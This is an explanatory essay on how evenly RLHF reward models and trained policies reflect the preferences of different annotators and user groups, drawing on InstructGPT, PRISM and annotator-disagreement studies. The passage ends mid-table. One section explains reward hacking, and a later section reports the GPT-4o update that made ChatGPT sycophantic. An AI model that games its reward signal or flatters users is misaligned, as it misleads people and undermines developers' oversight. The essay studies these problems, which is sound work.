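# How evenly RLHF captures people's preferences

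## How RLHF uses human judgements, and what capturing them evenly would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. A model that has only learned to continue text from the internet does not reliably follow a user's instructions, so developers pay people to read two or more answers to a prompt and pick the better one. They then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the method depends on people being able to recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it.

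Annotators make the comparisons, but the finished model serves users, who may never have given any feedback. Annotators often disagree, yet their choices are used to train one model, which has to give some answer to each prompt. How evenly that model reflects different people's preferences depends on the details of the procedure.

### From one comparison to a trained model

The clearest worked example is still InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. Less is public about later systems. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, no open model as of 2026 has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the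 feedback behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems.

OpenAI's team first had contractors write example answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Preference training starts from the resulting model, which is called the reference policy. "Policy" here means the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

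A prompt might ask for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The model generates between four and nine answers, and one of about 40 contractors ranks them. The contractor did not write the prompt and cannot see why the customer wanted the ideas, so part of the job is guessing what the customer meant. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a comparison, which is a record of the prompt, the two answers and the one chosen.

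Many projects now ask people how much better one answer is than another, on a scale of five or eight points. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this graded judgement to a binary one before training, which discards the strength of the preference. He also notes that the chosen answer need not be good, because it was only preferred to the alternatives shown, and all the answers may have been wrong.

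The comparisons then train a reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from the 1950s:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores.

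Training consists in finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

L(r) = − average over all comparisons of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Each comparison pulls the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected answer's, with a force equal to the probability the reward model gives to the rejected answer. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 80 choose the first. The forces balance when the reward model predicts an 80% chance that the first answer is chosen, because 80 comparisons then pull toward the first answer with a force of 0.2 each and 20 pull toward the second with a force of 0.8 each. The gap in scores is then log 4, about 1.39.

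In the last step the reward model takes the annotators' place. The policy produces answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. The objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in its usual form, has two parts:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy π near the reference policy π_ref, where the reward model has seen similar answers and its scores are more trustworthy. It also keeps the model from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. The optimum has an exact form:

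π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the trained policy is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. A smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, annotators would still pick the lower-scored one 27% of the time. Training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scored answer by 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in policy training.

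Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which rearranges this solution to write the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. With this expression in the Bradley–Terry loss, developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. In the ideal case, this reaches the same optimum as training with a separate reward model.

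### The preference homogeneity assumption

Nothing in these formulas refers to a particular annotator. The omission amounts to what Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call the preference homogeneity assumption: one reward function describes the whole population. Written out in full, it claims that there is a single function r such that, for every person i, every prompt x and every pair of answers,

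Pᵢ(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The right-hand side does not contain i, so the probability is the same for every person. Two people may still choose differently, but only by chance, as two tosses of the same coin may differ. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, also describe the comparison as following one probability model, whoever supplies the label.

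The assumption enters the standard loss at two points. The reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but no information about who is judging. When two annotators with opposite tastes compare the same pair of answers, the model has to fit both their choices with a single gap in scores. The loss also gives every comparison equal weight, so an annotator who completes 1,000 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who completes 100. If everyone shares one reward function, this does no harm, because it makes no difference whose comparisons the data contain.

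Ouyang's team made one change to the plain average when training InstructGPT. They divided the loss for each ranking by the number of pairs in it, so that each ranking, rather than each pair, had equal weight. Otherwise, a ranking of nine answers would have counted six times as much as a ranking of four. They did this to prevent the reward model from overfitting, which happened when strongly correlated pairs from the same ranking were mixed freely into the dataset. To save money, the team also had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data seldom show two people disagreeing about the same item.

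Data can contradict the assumption of homogeneity. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of people who each follow the Bradley–Terry model need not follow any Bradley–Terry model as a group. For example, suppose half of a population scores three answers a, b and c at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half is indifferent between them. Overall, people choose a over b 69% of the time, and b over c equally often. A single reward function that matched both figures would predict that people choose a over c 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. No three scores fit all three comparisons, however much data the developers collect, so the fitted scores are a compromise between the two halves.

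Developers can use the assumption without believing it. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and wrote that no training process could align a system to everyone's preferences at once. Yet the contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of cases, and contractors who had produced none of the training data did so at about the same rate. This is good evidence that a large part of what people want from an answer is shared, at least on the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent in 2021 and 2022 and when the alternative is a model that often ignored its instructions. It is weaker evidence of shared preferences on prompts where two competent answers differ in tone, caution or politics.

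### Four tests of evenness

A training procedure may be even in one sense and badly uneven in another, so four tests of evenness need separate names.

Coverage holds if people and prompts appear in the training data in the same proportions as among those the model serves. It depends only on the data, so developers can check it before training, but they must first decide what the proportions refer to. OpenAI's team limited the InstructGPT data to 200 prompts per customer account, which makes the data less like the actual traffic and more like the population of customers. Coverage can also differ between prompts and annotators. More than 96% of the dataset was in English, and choosing different annotators would not have changed that.

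Accuracy holds if the reward model predicts choices equally well for each group of people and each type of prompt. The survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) lists the version for groups of people as "overall accuracy equality", a long-established term in the fairness literature. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reward models in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. They treat each comparison as a yes-or-no question, whether the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and call a reward model τ-fair if a given measure of performance differs by no more than τ between any two groups. They add that τ = 0 is often unattainable. Their definition is broader than the one needed here, because the groups may consist of users or of people mentioned in a prompt.

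For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% for those in the group left out. The drop is small, but it compares contractors by whether they were in the training data, not by what kind of people they are. A reward model can hardly predict people's choices better than their own consistency allows, so if one group chooses more erratically than another, the model will be less accurate for that group even under a procedure that neglects nobody.

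Influence holds if an equal change in anyone's preferences moves the model equally. It fails when some people make more comparisons than others. It also fails, less obviously, because the logistic curve turns equal changes in preference into unequal changes in the probability of a choice. If an annotator who is indifferent between two answers comes to prefer the first by one unit of reward, her chance of picking it rises from 50% to 73%. If another annotator's preference for the first answer grows from four units to five, his chance of picking it rises from 98.2% to 99.3%, about a twentieth as much. A procedure that counts choices therefore responds mostly to changes in preference among people who are close to indifferent.

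Benefit holds if each group gets a similar share of what it could have had. Write U_g(π) for the average utility that group g draws from a policy, and π_g for the best policy that developers could have trained for that group alone. The group's share is then

[U_g(π) − U_g(π_ref)] / [U_g(π_g) − U_g(π_ref)]

which is the gain the group actually received from preference training, divided by the gain it could have received. Measuring from the reference policy has an advantage. The ratio stays the same if a group's utilities shift by a constant or stretch by a factor, so nobody has to decide whether one group's satisfaction is worth more than another's. An average across everyone is a different target. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for a mixed population should maximise the average reward over user types, since only weighted sums of the types' rewards give the same ordering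 of answers for every set of rewards that fits the data. A policy can reach that target and still leave a small group with little.

### An example with an 80/20 split

Suppose that group A makes up 80% of both annotators and users, and group B makes up the other 20%. Each prompt comes with two candidate answers. Members of the same group always prefer the same answer. The two groups agree on 70% of prompts and prefer opposite answers on the other 30%. Training prompts have the same mix as the prompts users send.

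Coverage is perfect in this case. On a disputed prompt, 80% of the comparisons favour A's answer, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher, as worked out above. The reward model then correctly predicts the following percentages of choices.

| | Agreed prompts (70%) | Disputed prompts (30%) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group B | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 94% |

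A developer who looks only at the overall accuracy of 94% cannot tell that the reward model is wrong about B on every prompt where B differs from A. Searching for a better reward model would not help, because the score does not depend on who is judging, so any score that is right for A on a disputed prompt is wrong for B. Favouring A on half the disputed prompts and B on the other half would bring accuracy to 85% for both groups, but overall accuracy would also fall to 85%. Anyone who selects reward models by overall accuracy will therefore reject the model that is equally accurate for both groups.

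Annotators have roughly equal influence on the reward model. If 100 annotators each judge a disputed pair once, a member of A who changes sides moves the fitted probability from 80% to 79%, and a member of B who changes sides moves it to 81%. But the ranking of the two answers doesn't flip until 31 members of A change sides.

How much B loses depends on how much the disputed prompts matter to it. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two answers half the time, and the trained policy always gives the higher-scoring one, as it nearly would under a weak KL penalty. If all prompts matter equally, A gets its preferred answer every time, which is 100% of its possible gain. B goes from getting its preferred answer 50% of the time to 70%, which is 40% of its possible gain. If each disputed prompt instead matters three times as much to B as an agreed one, B ends up slightly worse off than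 under the reference policy. The accuracy figures are the same in both cases, so they don't measure how much A and B benefit.

### Random noise and reward hacking

Two other faults of RLHF can look like uneven capture. One is random noise in the labels, which occurs when an annotator misreads an answer, gets tired or clicks the wrong button. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise separately from preference ambiguity, its term for cases without a single correct preference, as when one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. Errors that are independent of the content average out as more data is collected, but in the 80/20 example a hundred times more data would leave B's accuracy at 70%.

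Noise and disagreement can produce identical data. When 80 of 100 annotators choose the first answer, all 100 may mildly prefer it and choose it four times out of five, or 80 may always choose it and 20 never. The loss has the same minimum in both cases. Asking the same people again would distinguish them, because annotators would repeat their earlier choice 68% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. This check isn't possible with a dataset in which each item gets one judgement from one person.

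Treating the disagreement as noise can also make things worse. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each annotator a choice sharpness κ, so that the probability of a choice becomes σ(κ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). A low κ means that the annotator's choices track the shared reward poorly. The extension is sensible for careless annotators, but if it were fitted to groups A and B, it would rate B's members as less reliable because they depart from the pooled ranking on 30% of prompts. Their perfectly consistent choices would then count for less than in the original model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give conditions under which it is fair to treat disagreement as noise: annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, they hold stable views about it, and the task records those views without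 systematic distortion. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions, but judgements about harm or political neutrality often do not.

The other fault is reward hacking, in which the policy finds answers that score highly although people do not like them. It happens because the reward model is only an approximation and policy training pushes the model towards answers unlike any that annotators saw. Members of A will also dislike answers that exploit an error in the reward model, which distinguishes reward hacking from the fault in the 80/20 example. There, the reward model predicts A perfectly and the policy does what the objective specifies, but B still does badly. A stronger KL penalty limits both problems because it keeps the policy closer to where it started, but ordinary improvements to the reward model fix only reward hacking.

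### The claims behind the assumption

Ghafouri and colleagues describe RLHF as resting on a chain of assumptions: people have preferences about answers, the annotation task captures them, and aggregation recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. They focus on the first two, which they think come before the third, because debating how to combine preferences is pointless if the preferences were never there. RLHF also depends on further steps between an annotator's click and a user's experience. Halpern and colleagues observe that a reward model has to generalise simultaneously from the answers people judged to new answers, from the training prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to everyone else. Policy training then has to turn the model's scores into behaviour.

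Strict homogeneity would make some of this trivial. If everybody had the same reward function, 40 contractors would do as well as 40 million. Hardly anyone defends that version. The defensible version is that pooling everyone's comparisons gives nearly what an even procedure would give, and it needs all of the following to be at least roughly true:

1. The annotators and training prompts resemble the users and the prompts they send, or differ only in ways that do not affect which answer is better.
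2. A recorded choice expresses a preference that the annotator actually holds and would express again.
3. The candidate answers differ in the respects people care about, so that choosing between them gives people a way to express what they want.
4. One reward function fitted to the pooled comparisons stays close to what each group prefers, or departs from it by little where the stakes are high.
5. Policy training carries the reward model's judgements over to the policy without neglecting some kinds of prompt or turning a modest majority into a near certainty.

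## Whose judgements enter the data

Annotators need not resemble users if the differences between them don't affect which answer they judge better. A freelancer in Manila and a retired teacher in Leeds will usually agree on which of two summaries reports an article correctly, so it hardly matters which of them a developer hires. They are less likely to agree on how a model should discuss abortion. Counting people and prompts can reveal a mismatch, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the mismatch changes which answers are preferred.

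### How OpenAI recruited InstructGPT's annotators

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups. They could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they hired people based on their performance on a screening test.

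The test had four parts. Candidates flagged passages that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic or political ones, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers did both tasks too and counted how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set no strict pass mark but looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a grade of 6 for the written answers.

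Most of this test favoured candidates whose judgements were close to the researchers' own. A careful candidate who consistently wanted something different from an answer would do badly, as would a careless one. Only the self-assessment favoured variety.

The instructions narrowed the differences further. Contractors worked from detailed written guidance and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations, so a conscientious contractor might choose one answer in training and the other in evaluation. The researchers also told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the trained model hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires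 a cannonball at a pumpkin. If they are right, a more representative set of contractors following the same guidance would probably have produced a model that hedged in the same way.

Ouyang and colleagues describe their contractors as mostly English-speaking. Only 19 of them answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

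The prompts came from an equally narrow group of people. Early customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so the contractors wrote many of the prompts themselves: 89% of those for the imitation stage and 20% of those for the reward model. The rest came from customers who used OpenAI's experimental web interface, the Playground. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which tilted the group towards those employees' networks. Nearly half of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data were requests for a piece of writing, while only about 1% of the training prompts were requests for a moral judgement and 8% for an opinion. Contractors usually skipped prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, though they sometimes ran simple instructions in other languages through a translation service. The data therefore contain few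 of the prompts for which the choice of annotator would matter most.

### The test with held-out contractors

The best early evidence that such a narrow group can stand in for other people comes from the same project. Contractors who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. OpenAI had not screened these new contractors, so if screening had selected people with unusual tastes, and the model had learned those tastes, the new contractors should have liked its answers less. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) among the training contractors, so screening for agreement with the researchers had evidently not produced an unusually like-minded group.

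The test that split the training contractors into five groups supports the same conclusion, since the reward model's accuracy fell by only about three points on contractors whose comparisons it had not seen. But the reward model was a fairly coarse predictor. If two contractors agree 73% of the time, a model that always predicted the more popular answer could be right up to 84% of the time, and this one was right 72% of the time. A model that has learned mainly what contractors have in common, such as a dislike of answers that ignore the instruction, will be nearly as accurate on new contractors, whatever their other tastes.

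Neither test included anyone outside the vendors' workforce. The new contractors also came from Upwork and Scale AI, and everyone in the five-way split had passed the same screening. In the 80/20 example, the reward model would have the same 94% accuracy on a fresh sample of annotators with the same mix of A and B, and it would still favour A's answer on every disputed prompt. The agreement rates can't rule out this problem either, because two annotators drawn at random from that population would agree on about 90% of comparisons, more than in either of OpenAI's groups. The figures of 77.3% and 72.6% also measure agreement within each group, and two groups can each agree internally while favouring opposite answers.

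The small number of contractors limits whose judgements the data can contain. Even if OpenAI had drawn its 40 contractors at random from all users, a group making up 2% of users would have had a 45% chance of having no members among them. Ouyang and colleagues call their test preliminary and say that more study is needed of how the models perform for broader groups and on prompts where people disagree.

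### PRISM: ratings linked to the people who gave them

To measure whether the choice of annotators matters, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) uses an anonymised identifier to link every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the paid-research platform Prolific. Each person filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model, then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were meant to concern the participant's values, and two were meant to concern something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In later turns participants compared two answers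 from a single model, which were more alike than the opening answers.

OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, but PRISM's participants judged answers only to prompts they had written, so they knew what they had meant. They also received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to simplified census data and set quotas for other regions, but participants overall were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. All were crowdworkers who wrote in English. Such a sample probably hides some of the disagreement among the world's users. Asking participants to discuss controversial topics instead exaggerates disagreement, because those topics are less common in everyday use.

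People's backgrounds influenced what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised each one, controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of these associations were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did. If the same people supply both prompts and ratings, a developer who changes the mix of people therefore also changes the mix of prompts. But people of different backgrounds often asked similar questions. For example, one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Kirk and colleagues also found that ratings differed between people even when the prompts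 were the same.

Which model ranked highest depended on who was judging and what they asked. Compared with their overall ranks among the 21 models, Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among American participants, llama-7b seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b seven places higher in Africa. These were the largest shifts, and they were partly due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, sampling noise spread the collective preference fairly evenly over the ten best models. Rankings also varied by subject, with zephyr-7b doing well on controversial topics but not in open conversations, and claude-2 doing the reverse. A developer with perfectly representative annotators could therefore still choose the wrong model by giving them unrepresentative prompts.

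Kirk and colleagues then measured how users' satisfaction with a model depends on who chooses it. They took a random sample of participants, found the model with the highest average rating in that sample, and measured how well the rest of the population liked that model. They repeated this many times with samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole population, and with samples of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over. Small samples were more likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. Samples drawn from one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In the United States, for instance, the models chosen by 100 men suited the population as a whole less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from everyone.

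The models chosen by samples of White Americans suited the American population better, on average, than those chosen by representative samples of the same size, but they suited non-White Americans worse. A likely reason is that White people are the majority, so 100 of them give a steadier estimate of what the majority likes than a mixed sample of 100 does. Better coverage can therefore come with a lower average rating, and a developer who tunes recruitment to raise the average may end up recruiting fewer people from minorities.

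The most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will suit a whole population. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people with identical tastes would also split their choices among four answers of nearly equal quality if they chose with some randomness. The experiments also compared finished models, so they do not measure how much a different set of annotators would change a model in training.

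The survey answers give a better idea of where annotators are interchangeable. Participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and most people's ratings were close together. Ratings for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54 and were spread widely across the scale.

Participants also described in their own words how a model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded these answers by the values they mention. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Some who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. People asked for opposite things on human-like behaviour and guardrails. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see this as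 evidence that people want different things from AI, but people can hold a value without mentioning it in a few sentences, as the high ratings for accuracy in the same survey show. The coding was also only moderately reliable. Two coders had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The conflicts over guardrails and human-like behaviour are harder to explain by omissions or coding errors, and the choice of annotators will affect the result on those questions.

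### Feedback from deployed products

Developers can also collect judgements from users themselves. Lambert describes how many applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, or occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. Some developers train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models. Collecting judgements this way seems to solve the problem of coverage, because users judge answers to their own prompts and know what they wanted.

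Rating an answer is voluntary, and there seems to be no public measurement of which users do it. Differences in how often people rate could have a large effect. If a group makes up 20% of users and its members rate answers three times as often as everyone else, it supplies about 43% of the ratings. People who use the product daily contribute more than people who open it once a month, and people who have stopped using it contribute nothing.

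An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows another limit of such ratings. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, but many users found it absurdly flattering, and the company soon went back to an earlier version, as it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer post-mortem in May, OpenAI reported that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. According to passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the InstructGPT project and had since left OpenAI, understood this to be the first time the company had used such data as an additional reward. In remarks reproduced in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called using thumbs-up data risky because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could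 go wrong.

User judgements had also helped get the update released. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small share of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they use the product. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but favourable results from the user trials persuaded OpenAI to release it.

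The update combined several changes, and OpenAI thought each might have contributed, so the episode is not a clean test of user ratings. It does show that drawing judgements from real users doesn't guarantee a model they will want. A thumbs-up records how an answer struck someone at the time, and flattery may please people in a single exchange but annoy them after a week. OpenAI blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. It is unclear from OpenAI's published account whether the users who complained were the same people who had pressed thumbs-up a few days earlier.

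### Human and AI labels in 2026

Outsiders cannot even count the annotators and prompts behind current models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain that companies disclose little about how they align their models. Lambert reports that professional workforces, usually hired through specialised vendors, produce the preference data for the most popular models. A small contract costs around $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. The largest recent datasets that researchers can inspect come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer projects. Because the large developers' current practices are mostly unknown, the detailed evidence on coverage comes from InstructGPT, which is four years old, and from research datasets such as PRISM.

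Many newer teams skip human comparisons. They have an existing AI model choose between answers, or use a reward model that someone else trained. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that AI feedback is much cheaper and that early studies found that it matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks. In one well-known version, Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them to candidate answers.

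AI labels cover more prompts because a model can judge millions of comparisons, in languages and specialist fields where the developer could not find enough annotators. For some prompts, it hardly matters who judges. Lambert gives the example of mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers and mark the correct one as preferred.

When a model labels the data, it is much harder to assess whose judgements are included. Human judgement still comes from the people who wrote the principles, the people who wrote the labelling model's training text, and any annotators who helped train that model earlier. Nobody recruited these people to represent the users. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the principles for Constitutional AI drew on a United Nations declaration of human rights and the work of AI laboratories, and that the people who wrote them told the model to consider non-Western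 readers instead of consulting those readers. They found one attempt to involve the public in choosing principles, and it included only Americans.

A single labelling model also removes disagreement from the data. Suppose it always chooses group A's answer on disputed prompts in the 80/20 example, where human annotators would have split 80 to 20. With human labels, the gap in scores settles at 1.39. With unanimous labels, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the gap grows until training stops or another constraint limits it. The labels then contain no evidence that anyone disagreed. Developers can limit this by recording how uncertain the labelling model is, but that uncertainty may not match how divided people are. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calibrate such models against a more varied set of human raters.

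### What annotators are for

Whether any of these gaps is a fault depends on what the annotators are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of their role. Under the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Under the evidence account, they tell the designers facts or community views that the designers do not know. Under the authority account, they have a right to decide how the model behaves because they represent the public.

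| What annotators supply | Whom to choose | Should they represent the population? | Is agreement a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | No | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | No, though variety helps | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section, or people who know the community well | Usually | No |
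| Authority | A random, representative group | Yes | No |

A varied group of raters helps with factual questions because different people know different things. Someone who belongs to a group may also recognise a harm to it that outsiders miss, so a developer might want more members of a small minority than a representative sample would include.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and a screening test that rewards agreement with them suits that aim. On this account, the contractors' youth and education don't matter as long as they judged as OpenAI's staff would have. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was closer to the evidence account in its 2022 work. It let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean and did not filter them by agreement.

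Coyne mainly objects that developers mix these accounts without noticing. If annotators are there to report a community's standards, removing those who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose. He also warns that a company can present its model as the product of the public's judgement while keeping control through its instructions and screening, which makes the annotators seem partly responsible for harm. A representative sample is not enough to give annotators authority in his sense, because the company would also have to accept their decisions when it disagreed.

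He recommends choosing an account for each kind of question. A model's tone can follow the designers' taste, claims about drug dosage should be judged by people with the relevant knowledge, and offensiveness depends on what a community thinks. For political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer, he favours letting a representative public decide.

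This resolves part of the dispute over coverage. Forty contractors who represent no particular population may be adequate judges of whether a summary is accurate, but even if they all agreed, that would not justify using their choices to settle a political question for everyone. The weak point is the designers' freedom over tone and style, which Coyne defends partly because the company owns the product. Ownership may explain why a company need not consult its users, but it does not help a user who dislikes the result, so a model can faithfully extend its designers' judgement and still fail the test of benefit.

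## Whether a recorded choice expresses a stable preference

The standard loss weights every comparison equally, so an annotator's careful choice on a difficult question counts no more than a click on the left-hand answer to finish sooner. Recruiting annotators well does not solve this, because even a good annotator can misread an answer or have no view about it.

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated.

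### Four reasons for disagreement

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. One participant in PRISM, the dataset that links ratings to the people who gave them, asked a model when the world would end, and the model just repeated the question. The participant first rated this response 1 out of 100 and later rated it 47, probably without reading it properly the second time.

Annotators can also read their instructions differently. Suppose a user in Geneva writes that their elderly parents keep falling and asks where to find information on helping them. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose a list of local services, while one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will choose an answer that opens with sympathy. The two may want the same things from a model and disagree only about what "helpful" means in the guidelines.

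People form other answers only when asked. A PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and rated the same neutral reply 87 once and 54 another time. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the rating depended on how it seemed to the participant at the time.

Finally, some disagreements come from settled differences in values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea and the other lists methods. Someone who thinks hitting animals is always wrong will choose the first answer today and again next month.

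Collecting more labels averages out accidental errors. It averages out judgements made on the spot only if different things sway different people. If a phrase sways everyone in the same direction, it also sways the average. Disagreements persist however many labels a developer collects if people interpret the task differently or hold different values, and clearer instructions can fix only the differences in interpretation.

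### How agreement varies with the comparison

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared their annotators' choices with their own. They agreed with the least proficient annotators about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model. They agreed with the most proficient annotators about 85% of the time on the easiest, between a model's summary and one written by a person. This range reflects both annotator skill and the difficulty of the comparison. The effect of difficulty is clearer in the researchers' agreement with one another, which ranged from about 65% to about 80%. Since two people choosing at random would agree half the time, a hard comparison provides much less information than an easy one.

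When annotators compared summaries, using the majority of three labels instead of a single label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Random error would produce a similar gain. If everyone, including the researchers, picked the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree on 72% of comparisons, and a majority of three would agree with a researcher on 78%. But the figures would be the same if, for every pair, 83% of people consistently preferred one summary and 17% preferred the other.

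The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, which is more telling. Discussion can correct a slip or settle what counts as a good summary, but it seldom changes anyone's values. Some of the researchers may have given way to their colleagues, but developers can probably average away most of the disagreement about summaries safely.

### What divides annotators

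Open-ended requests to a chatbot leave more room for taste. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

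The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
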